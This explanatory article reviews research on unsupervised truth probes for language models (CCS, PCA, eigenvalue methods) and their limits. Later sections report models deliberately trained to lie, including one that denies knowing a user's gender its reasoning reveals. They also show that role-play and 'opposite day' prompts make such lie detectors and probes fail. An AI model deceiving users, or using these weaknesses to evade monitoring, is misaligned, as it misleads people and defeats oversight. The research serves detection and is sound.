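PCA seems to know nothing about logic, so its success could look like a coincidence. EleutherAI showed that it is partly built into the arithmetic. Let A be the projection of the first half of a pair onto some direction and B the projection of the second half. The variance of the difference is then:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

PCA finds the direction that maximizes this total. The first two terms favor large values, much as the confidence loss does. The last term favors directions on which the two halves disagree, similar to the consistency loss, because the covariance is negative when one half tends to be high where the other is low.

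But a direction can score well on variance alone. The first two rows below use the truth and animal axes from the earlier toy model. The third row adds a feature that is mostly the same in both halves but does not cancel completely.

| Direction | Var(A) | Var(B) | Cov(A, B) | Var(A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Subject is an animal | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Mostly shared feature | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

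PCA correctly excludes the animal axis, but it ranks the mostly shared feature above truth. The two halves of a pair usually agree on that feature, while the method needs one on which they differ. PCA still ranks it first because the feature varies so much that even the remaining differences between the halves are larger than their differences in truth.

EleutherAI's own method, VINC-S, gives separate weights to variance, negative covariance between the halves, similar scores for paraphrases, and agreement with any available labels.

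EleutherAI reports that variance turned out to be important when the team varied the weights, although the researchers had suspected it would be useless because they considered it unprincipled. Averaged over all layers, results were worse with the negative-covariance term, which encourages negation consistency, the logical property that motivated the whole approach. The best settings all included variance and left out this term. All the effects were small, and the models in this test had learned to make systematic errors, so the result may not hold for ordinary models.

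Researchers have since used the simpler searches widely. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package that contains both CCS and VINC, the label-free version of this method. The package uses VINC by default, and VINC trains faster than CCS. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) names PCA on pair differences as one of two prominent ways to turn contrasting pairs into a direction. The other subtracts the average activation of negative examples from that of positive ones, which requires labels.

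### Similar averages, different answers

Nearly equal averages do not mean that the methods succeed on the same questions. Fry and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent, where the supervised probe has the same form as CCS but trains on correct labels:

| Model and dataset | Random probes | PCA | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder, Amazon | 73 | 95 | 94 | 95 |
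| UnifiedQA encoder, BoolQ | 60 | 78 | 52 | 89 |
| DeBERTa, AG News | 65 | 83 | 50 | 94 |
| UnifiedQA decoder, BoolQ | 63 | 87 | 98 | 99 |
| UnifiedQA decoder, Amazon | 64 | 77 | 94 | 94 |

PCA averaged 73% across all the models and datasets tested, 2 points more than CCS. In the second and third rows, CCS does worse than a random direction, while PCA recovers much of the available information. In the last two rows, CCS nearly matches the supervised probe and PCA does much worse. These results give someone with unlabelled questions no reason to expect either method to be reliably better.

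The methods can also reach similar accuracy with very different directions. On IMDB film reviews with DeBERTa, PCA scored 95.0% and CCS 95.5%, but their directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.06. This is possible when truth affects many entries of the activation. For example, if truth affected two entries equally, a probe that uses only the first would be perpendicular to a probe that uses only the second, but both would give the same answers.

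To find out what CCS is optimizing, Fry and colleagues designed a loss with an adjustable balance:

L = λ·σₘ² − (1 − λ)·σ_d²

Here σ_d² is the average squared projection of the difference vectors, and σₘ² is the same quantity for the sums of the two halves. Reducing σₘ² makes the halves more nearly opposite. When λ is 0, only the difference vectors count and the method is equivalent to PCA. Values of λ between 0.90 and 0.99, which put most of the weight on making the halves opposite, gave the directions most similar to CCS. Their average cosine similarity to CCS was 0.63, compared with 0.78 between two CCS probes and 0.17 between PCA and CCS.

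The most accurate value of λ ranged from 0 to 0.99, depending on the model and dataset. Using the best value in each case gave an average accuracy of 76%, about 4 points above CCS. Finding those values required labels, so the gain shows that CCS's balance is imperfect but doesn't provide a way to improve it without labels.

### Removing each part of the loss

Schouten and Bloem tested the two parts of the CCS loss separately in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. They ran this test with Llama 2 7B on the five of their nine datasets where CCS worked well, reading activations at the answer token. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

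| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence loss only | Consistency loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Locations of cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDB reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

Removing the consistency loss barely changes accuracy on four of the five datasets, whereas accuracy drops sharply without the confidence loss.

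The confidence loss must do more than stop the probe from giving a probability of 0.5 everywhere, which would satisfy the consistency loss. Schouten and Bloem trained a probe with the consistency loss alone and blocked both routes to that solution. They fixed the length of θ at 1, so it could not shrink to zero, and they removed every direction along which the training activations do not vary at all. Accuracy was still only between 58 and 74%.

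When θ has a fixed length, training can push probabilities towards 0 or 1 only by choosing a direction on which activations have large projections. The confidence loss therefore pulls the probe towards directions of high variance, as PCA does. Schouten and Bloem checked this on IMDB by measuring how much of each probe's direction lay along the top principal components of the activations. Probes trained with only the consistency loss had almost none of their direction there. Adding the confidence loss increased the share, and probes trained with only the confidence loss had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first component.

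This explains much of the agreement between CCS and PCA, but the test used probes with no bias and activations centred on zero. Such a probe could not get a low confidence loss by rejecting every text. The original CCS probe has a bias and could do this, so it may need the consistency loss more than the probes in this test did. The test also omitted the datasets where CCS is unreliable.

### Consistency relative to variance

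The consistency loss fails on its own because it measures agreement in absolute terms. Suppose the two halves of a pair project to 0.02 and 0.01 on one direction. The sigmoid gives probabilities of 0.505 and 0.5025, which add up to 1.0075, so the consistency loss is about 0.00006. On another direction, the halves project to 2 and −1.6, which gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.17 and a loss of about 0.0024. The second direction's loss is about forty times higher, even though only the second direction separates the halves.

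Schouten and Bloem argue that the right measure is relative contrast consistency, which compares the sum of the two projections with their size. One version divides the squared sum by the sum of the squares, giving 0 when the halves are exact opposites and 2 when they are identical. The first direction scores 0.03²/(0.02² + 0.01²) = 1.8 and the second scores 0.4²/(2² + 1.6²) = 0.02, so the second direction, which separates the halves, is more consistent by this measure. In CCS, the confidence loss is a rough substitute for this comparison. It steers the probe away from directions with tiny projections, but it also steers it toward high-variance directions, even when truth does not lie along them.

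Both of the methods that Schouten and Bloem propose can be written as eigenproblems, which a computer solves directly:

- **Difference-relative contrast** takes the variance of the difference and subtracts the variances of the two halves. By the formula above, this leaves −2 Cov(A, B).
- **Ratio-relative contrast** divides the variance of the difference by the sum of the two variances.

In the toy table, truth scores 2 on the first measure and the mostly shared feature scores −12. On the second, truth scores 2, the highest possible value, and the mostly shared feature scores 0.33. Both measures therefore select truth, which PCA did not. Because (A − B)² + (A + B)² = 2A² + 2B², searching for unusually large differences is equivalent to searching for unusually small sums.

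The distinction matters most at the full stop after the answer. There, the top principal component fails on three datasets where CCS succeeds. These are accuracies in percent, with the lowest, median and highest of the 30 CCS probes:

| Dataset, at the full stop | CCS | Top principal component | Difference-relative | Ratio-relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 92 / 92 / 92 | 56 | 93 | 94 |
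| Locations of cities | 98 / 98 / 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 92 / 93 / 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| IMDB reviews | 87 / 88 / 89 | 87 | 89 | 88 |
| EntailmentBank | 48 / 93 / 94 | 86 | 89 | 90 |

PCA found the truth direction in the first three rows but ranked it below the top component. The second component was 97% accurate for cities and 92% for Amazon, and the fourth was 94% accurate for number comparisons. Truth could therefore be read at the full stop even though it was not the largest source of difference between the halves, which limits the claim that it is a salient feature. At the answer token, the top component's accuracy was within about a percentage point of CCS's on all three datasets.

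The eigenvalue methods also remove CCS's dependence on a random start. On EntailmentBank, an unlucky CCS run did no better than guessing, while the two eigenvalue methods scored 89% and 90% every time, slightly below CCS's median. Keeping the lowest-loss run out of ten, as Burns and colleagues do, may also avoid such runs.

### What the eigenvalues diagnose

An eigenproblem yields a ranked list of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the two halves of the contrast pairs differ along it. To test whether these directions can separate several features, Schouten and Bloem wrote four statements about each city, affirming or denying that it lies in the right country or a wrong one. The first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements that named the right country from those that named a wrong one, and the third separated negated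 statements from affirmative ones.

If an ordinary set of contrast pairs isolates a single feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the others. This is true of Amazon reviews, where every CCS run succeeded. On SNLI, where the accuracy of CCS varied widely between runs, the eigenvalues are much closer together. Across the datasets, CCS is less reliable where several directions have similar eigenvalues. Computing eigenvalues requires no labels, so people could use them as a warning that CCS may be unreliable, even on questions they cannot answer.

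On COPA, the dataset about causes and effects, two eigenvalues stand out. The top direction tracked whether an event was pleasant, and the second was better at picking the right answer. Schouten and Bloem worked out what the top direction tracked by reading the examples with the most extreme projections. After a prompt about a scientist who conducted an experiment, "She fabricated her data" projected to 3.91 and "She validated her theory" to −2.94. The second direction was 70% accurate, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs, at 68%. This suggests that Llama 2 represented more about the right answers than a typical CCS probe recovered.

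The eigenvalues did not show which of the two directions was truth. Schouten and Bloem could check their interpretation against COPA's labels, but on questions without known answers, someone would have to identify the truth direction by reading examples, which is harder when the reader cannot tell which examples are true.

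## Whether the probe knows more than the model says

A probe could score well by detecting only which answer the model is about to give. It would then be wrong whenever the model's answer was wrong, which is when people would need it most. Burns and colleagues argue that CCS also recovers information that a model's outputs do not reflect. Testing this requires cases where the output is poor but the activations still contain the right answer. Burns and colleagues looked for such cases by using a misleading prompt and by testing a model whose outputs carry little information. Later researchers had more control because they trained models to give particular wrong answers on cue.

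### A prefix of absurd answers

Language models tend to continue a text in the way it began, so a model that has just processed several false answers may well produce another. Burns and colleagues therefore started each of their usual prompts with seven questions and absurd answers, such as that Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955, that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, and that the square root of banana is 42. They hoped this prefix would make the outputs worse without affecting the information in the activations.

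These are the average accuracies over the ten datasets, in percent:

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | Same, with prefix | CCS | Same, with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 71.5 | 73.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 70.9 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 75.0 |
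| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 65.4 | 71.2 | 71.2 |

With the prefix added, zero-shot prompting on UnifiedQA lost 9.5 points of accuracy, while CCS gained 1.7. CCS then led by 12.9 points, so on at least 12.9% of all prompts it was right where zero-shot prompting was wrong. The probe was therefore not just repeating the model's answers.

Among the other models, only T5 shows the same pattern, and the effect is weaker. The prefix barely affected most of the rest, and it raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy by 3.2 points. On DeBERTa, CCS lost 3.1 points while prompting lost only 0.8, which eliminated CCS's lead. Without UnifiedQA and T0, the prefix raises the average accuracy of prompting by 0.2 points. The evidence that CCS withstands misleading prompts therefore comes mainly from one model.

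Even on UnifiedQA, the result isn't due to the CCS loss alone. The supervised ceiling stayed at about 90% with the prefix, so the information was still in the activations. The two-humped direction, a simpler label-free method, rose from 80.0% to 83.4%, though the top principal component fell from 78.8% to 76.7%.

### What the prefix did to the output

In a footnote, Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the falsehoods may have had little to do with the drop in accuracy. They suggest that the prefix may have hurt UnifiedQA because it was unlike the model's training inputs.

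Burns and colleagues also looked at which tokens UnifiedQA rated most probable on film reviews. Without the prefix, the top two were "positive" and "negative". With it, irrelevant tokens ranked above them, many of them numbers, like some of the answers in the prefix. Burns and colleagues take this as some evidence that the model was producing false text by imitating its context. But a number is irrelevant to a question about a review's sentiment rather than a false answer to it. UnifiedQA also scored 70.9% in zero-shot prompting, which compares only the two answer words, whereas a model that consistently preferred the false word would score below 50%.

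The prefix seems to have confused the model more than it misled it. CCS still worked despite that confusion, which is useful in itself. But the method was meant for models that represent one answer and output another, and because of the caveat about correct answers, this experiment can't show whether CCS works on them.

### Where the probe reads

The result for UnifiedQA also depends on where the activations come from. The 83.8% is for the encoder. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on the decoder's activations instead, the prefix lowered its accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, a loss of 7.5 points, compared with 9.5 points for prompting. So CCS can be nearly as sensitive to the prefix as prompting is when it uses activations close to the output.

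Burns and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from the difference between layers. They argue that if CCS only recovered what the model was about to output, it should work best at the last layer, but on T5 and UnifiedQA it worked best in the middle. This is suggestive, but a middle layer might hold a clearer version of the answer the model goes on to give, and a layer's accuracy does not show whether its answers differ from the output.

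*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* gives another sign that the layer matters. Roger tested CCS on GPT-J with text added after the answer. A full stop made no difference, but "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" sometimes sharply reduced accuracy at the last layer. The same suffixes did much less harm to accuracy eight layers earlier in the 28-layer network.

UnifiedQA's encoder was unaffected at either layer, and its last layer gave the best results. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding about middle layers, because the end of the encoder is roughly halfway through an encoder-decoder network.

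A probe that reads the last layer right after the answer may appear to detect truth in general but stop working when the text continues. The usual setup did not reveal this weakness for GPT-J, and it would affect anyone checking statements in the middle of a long document.

### A model with uninformative outputs

Burns and colleagues also tested a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words, without the fine-tuning on sentence pairs used in the main comparison. If its input contains no masks, its most likely output at each position is usually the word already there, which gives little evidence of whether the text is true.

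They made the output even less informative by moving the answer word. Each prompt described the review as positive or negative before giving the review, so the text no longer ended with the answer. CCS still read the last token's activation. On Amazon reviews it was 93.7% accurate, about the same as with the fine-tuned model and ordinary prompts.

For comparison, they extracted an answer from the model's outputs in three steps:

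1. At the last token of each text, subtract the model's score for "negative" from its score for "positive".
2. Subtract the result for the text that calls the review negative from the result for the text that calls it positive.
3. Set the threshold so that half the reviews count as positive.

This gave an accuracy of 71.6%. The test set had 400 reviews, so chance cannot explain a 22-point gap.

The baseline's design made it weak, since nothing at the end of a finished review called for either word. Masking the answer word would have matched the model's training and might have given much better results. Even a random direction might have beaten these outputs, given how well untrained probes did on reviews with DeBERTa in experiments by Fry and colleagues.

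The result shows that CCS can work without informative outputs. However, nothing in the experiment led the model to favour a false answer, so it can't show whether the true answer can still be read from a model's activations when the model favours a false one. Burns and colleagues say they did not test CCS on models that actively lie because they knew of no suitable setup, and they suggest lie detection as a good stress test.

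### Models trained to make Bob's mistakes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created a setup in which they knew both the right answer and the wrong one the model would give. As in EleutherAI's test of VINC-S, the models answered correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and made systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob".

Bob's mistakes follow fixed rules. On addition problems, Bob's answer is the true sum with its first digit raised by one, so for 34 + 25 the model accepts 69 and rejects 59. Bob calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. Mallen and colleagues wrote rules like these for 12 datasets and fine-tuned eight base models (six sizes of Pythia, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B) on each dataset, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

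This is a much better test than the absurd prefix. The same model gives the right answers in Alice's contexts, so the information is available to it. In Bob's contexts, a probe that follows the output will give Bob's answers, while one that follows the model's knowledge will still give Alice's.

Mallen and colleagues tried two label-free probes, CCS and the top principal component of the pair differences. They used labelled examples from the training contexts to decide which side of each probe meant "true". This is stricter than the original procedure, which chose whichever side scored better on each test set. In the main experiment, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. This imitates the case where people can check only easy questions and the model errs on hard ones.

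They measured how well each probe ranked true answers above false ones, with 0.5 as chance. They then calculated the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

share recovered = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a supervised probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on correct answers in Alice's. On hard questions, the averages are 0.53 and 0.87. A share of 0 means the probe is no better than Bob's answers, and a share of 1 means it matches what a probe can read in Alice's contexts. These are the average shares recovered:

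| Probe | Trained on Alice, tested on Bob | Trained on easy Alice, tested on hard Bob | Trained on everything, tested on hard Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Top principal component | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Logistic regression on pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 | – |

CCS trained on Alice's easy questions recovered more than half the gap, which corresponds to a ranking score of about 0.71. The probe had never been trained on contexts where the model gave wrong answers. This result is the strongest evidence that CCS can find information that contradicts the model's output.

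The averages combine very different results across tasks. On review sentiment, CCS recovered 0.93 of the gap, about the same as the supervised probe. On entailment, it recovered 0.35, while the supervised probe recovered 0.86. On subtraction, CCS recovered more than the supervised probe, 0.59 compared with 0.49.

CCS also missed much of the available information. A supervised probe that Mallen and colleagues trained on correct answers in Bob's contexts recovered 98% of the gap. Training the models to make Bob's mistakes had hardly reduced what a probe could read from them, even at the last layer.

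### Which layers kept the answer

Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and chose a layer without looking at Bob's answers. They measured how far each probe's score in its training contexts was above 0.5, then picked the earliest layer where this margin was at least 95% of the best one. This usually favours middle layers over late ones with similar scores.

The choice of layer mattered most for supervised probes. In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's contexts usually kept giving correct answers in Bob's. In later layers, they sometimes gave Bob's wrong answers instead, as a probe that tracks the model's output would.

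CCS and the top principal component rarely switched in this way. Their performance in Bob's contexts was closely related to their performance in Alice's, while supervised probes were much less predictable. This is an advantage for someone who can check a probe only where the model is truthful. But the label-free probes often did poorly in Alice's contexts too, so the fact that they rarely switched in Bob's was often of limited use.

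### When the training data includes Bob

The results in the last column of the table are the most damaging for CCS, because the method's appeal is that people can train it directly on questions they cannot answer. When Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, including those in Bob's contexts, the share it recovered fell from 0.54 to 0.15, even though they used Alice's answers to choose the sign. They conclude that these methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised".

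They don't establish why the mixture did so much harm. One possible reason is that Bob's answers add a second feature that takes opposite values in the two halves of each pair. Whatever the cause, the higher score depended on knowing in which contexts the model was truthful, which someone with only unlabelled questions would not know.

The label-free methods were also sensitive to the wording of the prompts. With Mistral 7B, Mallen and colleagues replaced the single wording for each dataset with a mixture of at least ten. The share recovered by CCS fell from 0.67 to about zero, and that of the top principal component from 0.59 to 0.06. The supervised probe on pairs dropped only from 0.87 to 0.83. Putting the varied texts into a standard format that ended with a question about whether the statement was factually correct raised CCS to 0.52 and the top principal component to 0.64.

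Mallen and colleagues urge caution about all the results for contrast pairs, because the fine-tuning data ended before the answer and the activations at the answer token therefore come from text unlike anything in that data. The setup may also make the problem easier than it would be in practice, because training on Alice's correct answers encourages each model to retain them. A model that learned its mistakes from people might have had no comparable training. They also describe a harder case, in which a model always relies on something that differs from the truth only on questions people can't check. There would then be no context in which the model relied on the truth, as it does here for "Alice".

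### Activations that change with the conversation

The quirky models kept the right answer in a form that worked for both characters, but other experiments show that models do not always do this. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how truth probes responded to earlier sentences that supported or contradicted a claim. The probes were generally sensitive to context, and their outputs often changed even when the context should not have affected whether the claim was true.

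In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a supervised probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect answers to basic yes-no questions. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers, the probe rated false answers to new questions as more factual than true ones.

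This could mean that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day prompts to its training data. The new probe's direction had to work even when the instructions reversed the answers. They tested it on role-play conversations, including one in which the model came to describe itself as a god. The probe was still fairly accurate on basic science questions, but its ratings flipped on questions related to the conversation.

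The flips appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as a probe could reliably detect factuality, and persisted in later layers. Using an earlier layer, which helped with the suffix on GPT-J, would therefore not have solved this problem.

Lampinen and colleagues did not test CCS, and when one direction flips, another direction in the activations might still encode the right answer. But their result undermines the assumption that a direction found in ordinary questions will keep its meaning when a model starts saying false things.

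### Personas, misconceptions and trained liars

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, give reason to think that another direction can sometimes be found. They asked three models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 true and false answers. They then tested whether probes could rank the answers by truth. In a harder version, they put both the true and the false answers after the same persona prompt, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting the persona.

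They did not test CCS, but two of the eight earlier probes they tested come close to it in needing few or no truth labels. One applies PCA to activation differences between instructions to be honest and instructions to be untruthful. The other uses a single contrast pair, the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" These are the ranking scores on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Obedience test |
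|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on honesty instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Single contrast pair | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| New supervised probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the obedience test, the right answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong one follows it. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]". The PCA probe nearly always ranked the wrong answer above the right one. Its training pairs differ in their instructions, while CCS uses pairs that differ in their answers, so CCS might not make the same mistake.

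The last row shows that Llama's activations still distinguished true from false answers during role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues found this direction using labelled examples in which the model was told to answer incorrectly. They tested it on single questions, so the probe might still fail in long conversations like those in which Lampinen and colleagues saw flips.

Common misconceptions are a more natural source of falsehoods than personas. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* compared CCS with ICM, which makes careful use of the model's outputs, on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite such misconceptions. ICM recovered much more of the truth than CCS did.

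Detecting models that have been trained to lie is harder still. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute tested four lie detectors, but not CCS. They argue that earlier evidence is difficult to interpret because a model trained to say false things may not represent them as false. It may have come to believe them or merely learned a fixed response.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to lie, and the models' written reasoning revealed the information that their answers denied. One model's reasoning identified the user as a woman, and the model used feminine forms when translating into French, but when asked, it answered that it did not know the user's gender. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers. Two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities had median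 balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85 when prompts told ordinary models to lie, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie, where 0.5 is chance.

A detector that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning gave them away. The probes were trained on labelled examples of prompted lying, so their failure does not show that CCS would fail too. Canavan and colleagues tested CCS in 2026 but left out models that might deliberately interfere with the search.

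## Whether the direction stands for truth or for something else

The tests with quirky models show that CCS can sometimes recover an answer that contradicts the model's output, but they don't show what the direction represents. A probe could score well on film reviews by checking whether the answer word matches the tone of the review, and on news articles by checking whether the chosen topic shares vocabulary with the text. Neither check would help with other kinds of questions.

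### One direction for many tasks

Burns and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on all the others. If a probe had learned only what makes a review positive, it should do no better than chance at choosing the topic of an encyclopedia entry. But on most datasets, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the test dataset itself. Training on Amazon reviews gave an average transfer accuracy of 71.8%, 0.6 points higher than the average without transfer. That difference is within the margin of error, so it is better evidence that transfer barely lowers accuracy than that it raises it. Burns and colleagues speculate that reviews make good training data because a model's representations of right and wrong answers are especially different when the task is easy.

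Burns and colleagues made transfer easier by normalizing each test dataset separately and using its labels to choose which side of the probe meant "true". Almost any direction would show some transfer, since even the untrained probes in Fry and colleagues' tests averaged 64% accuracy, although on a different mix of models and datasets.

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger took a more direct approach by training a single probe on many tasks. The test again covered UnifiedQA and GPT-J on datasets where supervised probes did well. The shared probe was not significantly less accurate than separate probes for each dataset. Roger concluded that CCS does not simply find an odd shortcut for each dataset. But nobody yet knew, Roger added, whether the shared feature corresponded to the model's "beliefs". Burns agreed, and doubted that the models of the time had beliefs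 in any deep sense.

Several features other than truth would pass both tests, such as whether an answer fits the text before it, whether a person would give it, and whether the model itself would give it. All three apply equally to reviews, topics and stories, and they mostly coincide with truth on datasets with well-known answers. Transfer is therefore good evidence against shortcuts that work on only one dataset, but not against these features.

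### Twenty directions with similar accuracy

Roger also tested whether the direction is unique, using a procedure suggested by Nora Belrose of EleutherAI:

1. Train a CCS probe in the usual way.
2. Train another, but require its direction to be perpendicular to the first.
3. Keep going, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds when the probes were trained on all the datasets together. On UnifiedQA, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%. If only one direction carried information about the right answers, the second probe should have done little better than chance. Ordinary CCS runs tended to find similar directions, so training is more likely to find some directions than others, but many others would have worked almost as well. Roger concluded that there are many "truth-like" features and that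 it might be hard to tell which of them, if any, represents what the model believes.

Burns disagreed with that reading. Two directions that sort questions into the same two groups are equivalent for the purposes of CCS, however much their numbers differ. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a space with a thousand dimensions, many different boundaries will separate them. A commenter gave a simple example in which every entry of an activation is a copy of the same number plus a little noise. Each entry then works as a good probe, and the directions for different entries are perpendicular, although the activation contains only one piece of information.

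The figures for UnifiedQA support Burns on this point. Two probes that are right on 92% and 91% of the questions must agree on at least 83% of them, because they can disagree only where one is wrong. But this applies only to the test questions, all of which have answers that people know.

In a second experiment, Roger used labels to compute the average normalized activation of the true texts and that of the false ones, then removed the direction of the difference between them from every activation. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. Removing the direction found by CCS had lowered accuracy by only a point. CCS therefore finds a direction that sorts answers well but does not contain all the linear information about them, so it is poorly suited to experiments that try to delete a model's knowledge of the truth and observe the effect.

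Two different features could produce this result, which Burns took as a sign that there "really is just functionally one truth-like feature". As a toy model, suppose axis 1 encodes whether a text is true and axis 2 encodes whether most people would call it true. On questions that people answer correctly, true texts lie around (1, 1) and false texts around (−1, −1), with random noise on each axis. Either axis alone makes a good probe. The two averages differ by (2, 2), and removing that direction leaves only the difference between the two coordinates. This difference averages zero for true and false texts alike, so a linear probe can no longer separate them. The removal eliminates both features, even though they would have opposite values on any question that most people get wrong.

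Another commenter made a similar point with simulated data and suggested that the result was more about linear algebra than about language models. Roger agreed that the result wasn't specific to neural networks, but noted that the removal does not always work, because a few extreme values can pull an average away from most of the data.

So the two experiments don't show whether the 20 directions are versions of one feature or a mixture of several. To find out, someone would need to compare the probes on questions where a probe that tracks truth would give a different answer from one that tracks something else.

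### Zero loss for any feature of the question

Burns and colleagues expected the direction to stand for truth because truth is consistent under negation, and they thought few other features in a language model would be. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that the CCS loss does not by itself justify this expectation.

Their first theorem starts from any feature h that gives each question a 0 or a 1. It can be as irrelevant as whether the question begins with "Are". Define a probe that gives the text with the first answer the probability p⁺ = h and the text with the second answer the probability p⁻ = 1 − h. The two always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The probe's averaged output is ½ (h + 1 − (1 − h)) = h, so it simply reports the irrelevant feature. Here is the result for four questions:

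| Question | Right answer | p⁺ ("yes") | p⁻ ("no") | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Are sharks mammals? | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Is Paris in France? | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Is Paris in Spain? | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |

The probe scores a text 1 if it begins with "Are" and ends in "yes", or if it begins with "Is" and ends in "no". It gets two of the four right, no better than guessing, yet no probe can have a lower loss.

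The second theorem covers imperfect probes, the only kind that training produces. As shown earlier, replacing each of a question's two probabilities p with 1 − p reverses the probe's answer and leaves the symmetric version of the loss unchanged. Making this swap only on selected questions can therefore turn a probe into one that gives any chosen set of answers, without changing the loss.

Both theorems allow the probe to be any function of the text. A CCS probe is linear, so it can track whether a question begins with "Are" only if some direction in the activations represents that feature combined with the answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the unwanted probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. Linearity restricts the probe less when the training set is small, because some direction then matches almost any division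 of the texts. But such a probe will keep working on new questions only if the model represents the combination it depends on.

The theorems show that logic alone can't establish that CCS finds truth. Every possible set of answers can have the same low loss, so a low loss can't be the reason to believe that a probe has found truth. If CCS does find truth, that is because of which combinations the model represents and how strongly, and only experiments can determine that.

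### Planted distractions

Farquhar and colleagues therefore added other features to the prompts and checked whether CCS found those instead. They used three models: T5; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions; and Chinchilla, an autoregressive model with 70 billion parameters. The questions came from film reviews (IMDB), BoolQ and DBpedia. For each setting they trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starts and reported all 50, not just the one with the lowest loss. They also tested the top principal component and k-means, which sorts the difference vectors into two clusters.

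The first distraction was a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", added after the answer. On film reviews with Chinchilla, the label-free methods scored highly with ordinary prompts, but their accuracy at judging the review fell to 50% with the random words added. The principal component and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. The CCS probes split into two groups, and a substantial number of them identified the random word 100% of the time. The probes differed only in their random initialization, so what each one learned depended on that initialization.

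Real data seldom contain anything so odd, so the second distraction was an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, gave the review, and added Alice's opinion of it, which was randomly set to positive or negative. It ended with "What do you think?" and a reply containing one of the two answer words. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but not the sentiment of the review. This time the CCS probes did not split into groups, and the problem appeared in every layer of Chinchilla the researchers examined.

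Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may not represent Alice's opinion. It might only detect whether the answer word matches the word in the sentence about Alice, which would give identical results. Also, after a statement that everybody copies Alice, the natural way to complete "I think it is" is with Alice's answer, so a probe that detects the expected answer would also look like a probe for Alice's opinion. All three readings count against CCS, because in each the probe tracks something other than the review's sentiment, but they differ in how often the problem should arise on ordinary text.

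In the third experiment, the final question did not state an opinion. Each prompt showed three solved examples in which Alice picked the topic of a text, followed by a fourth for the probe to classify. In the altered version, Alice disliked capitalism and gave the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company. Half the test texts were about companies. The researchers used only the other half to choose each probe's sign, so that reversing all of a probe's answers could not mask its errors about companies.

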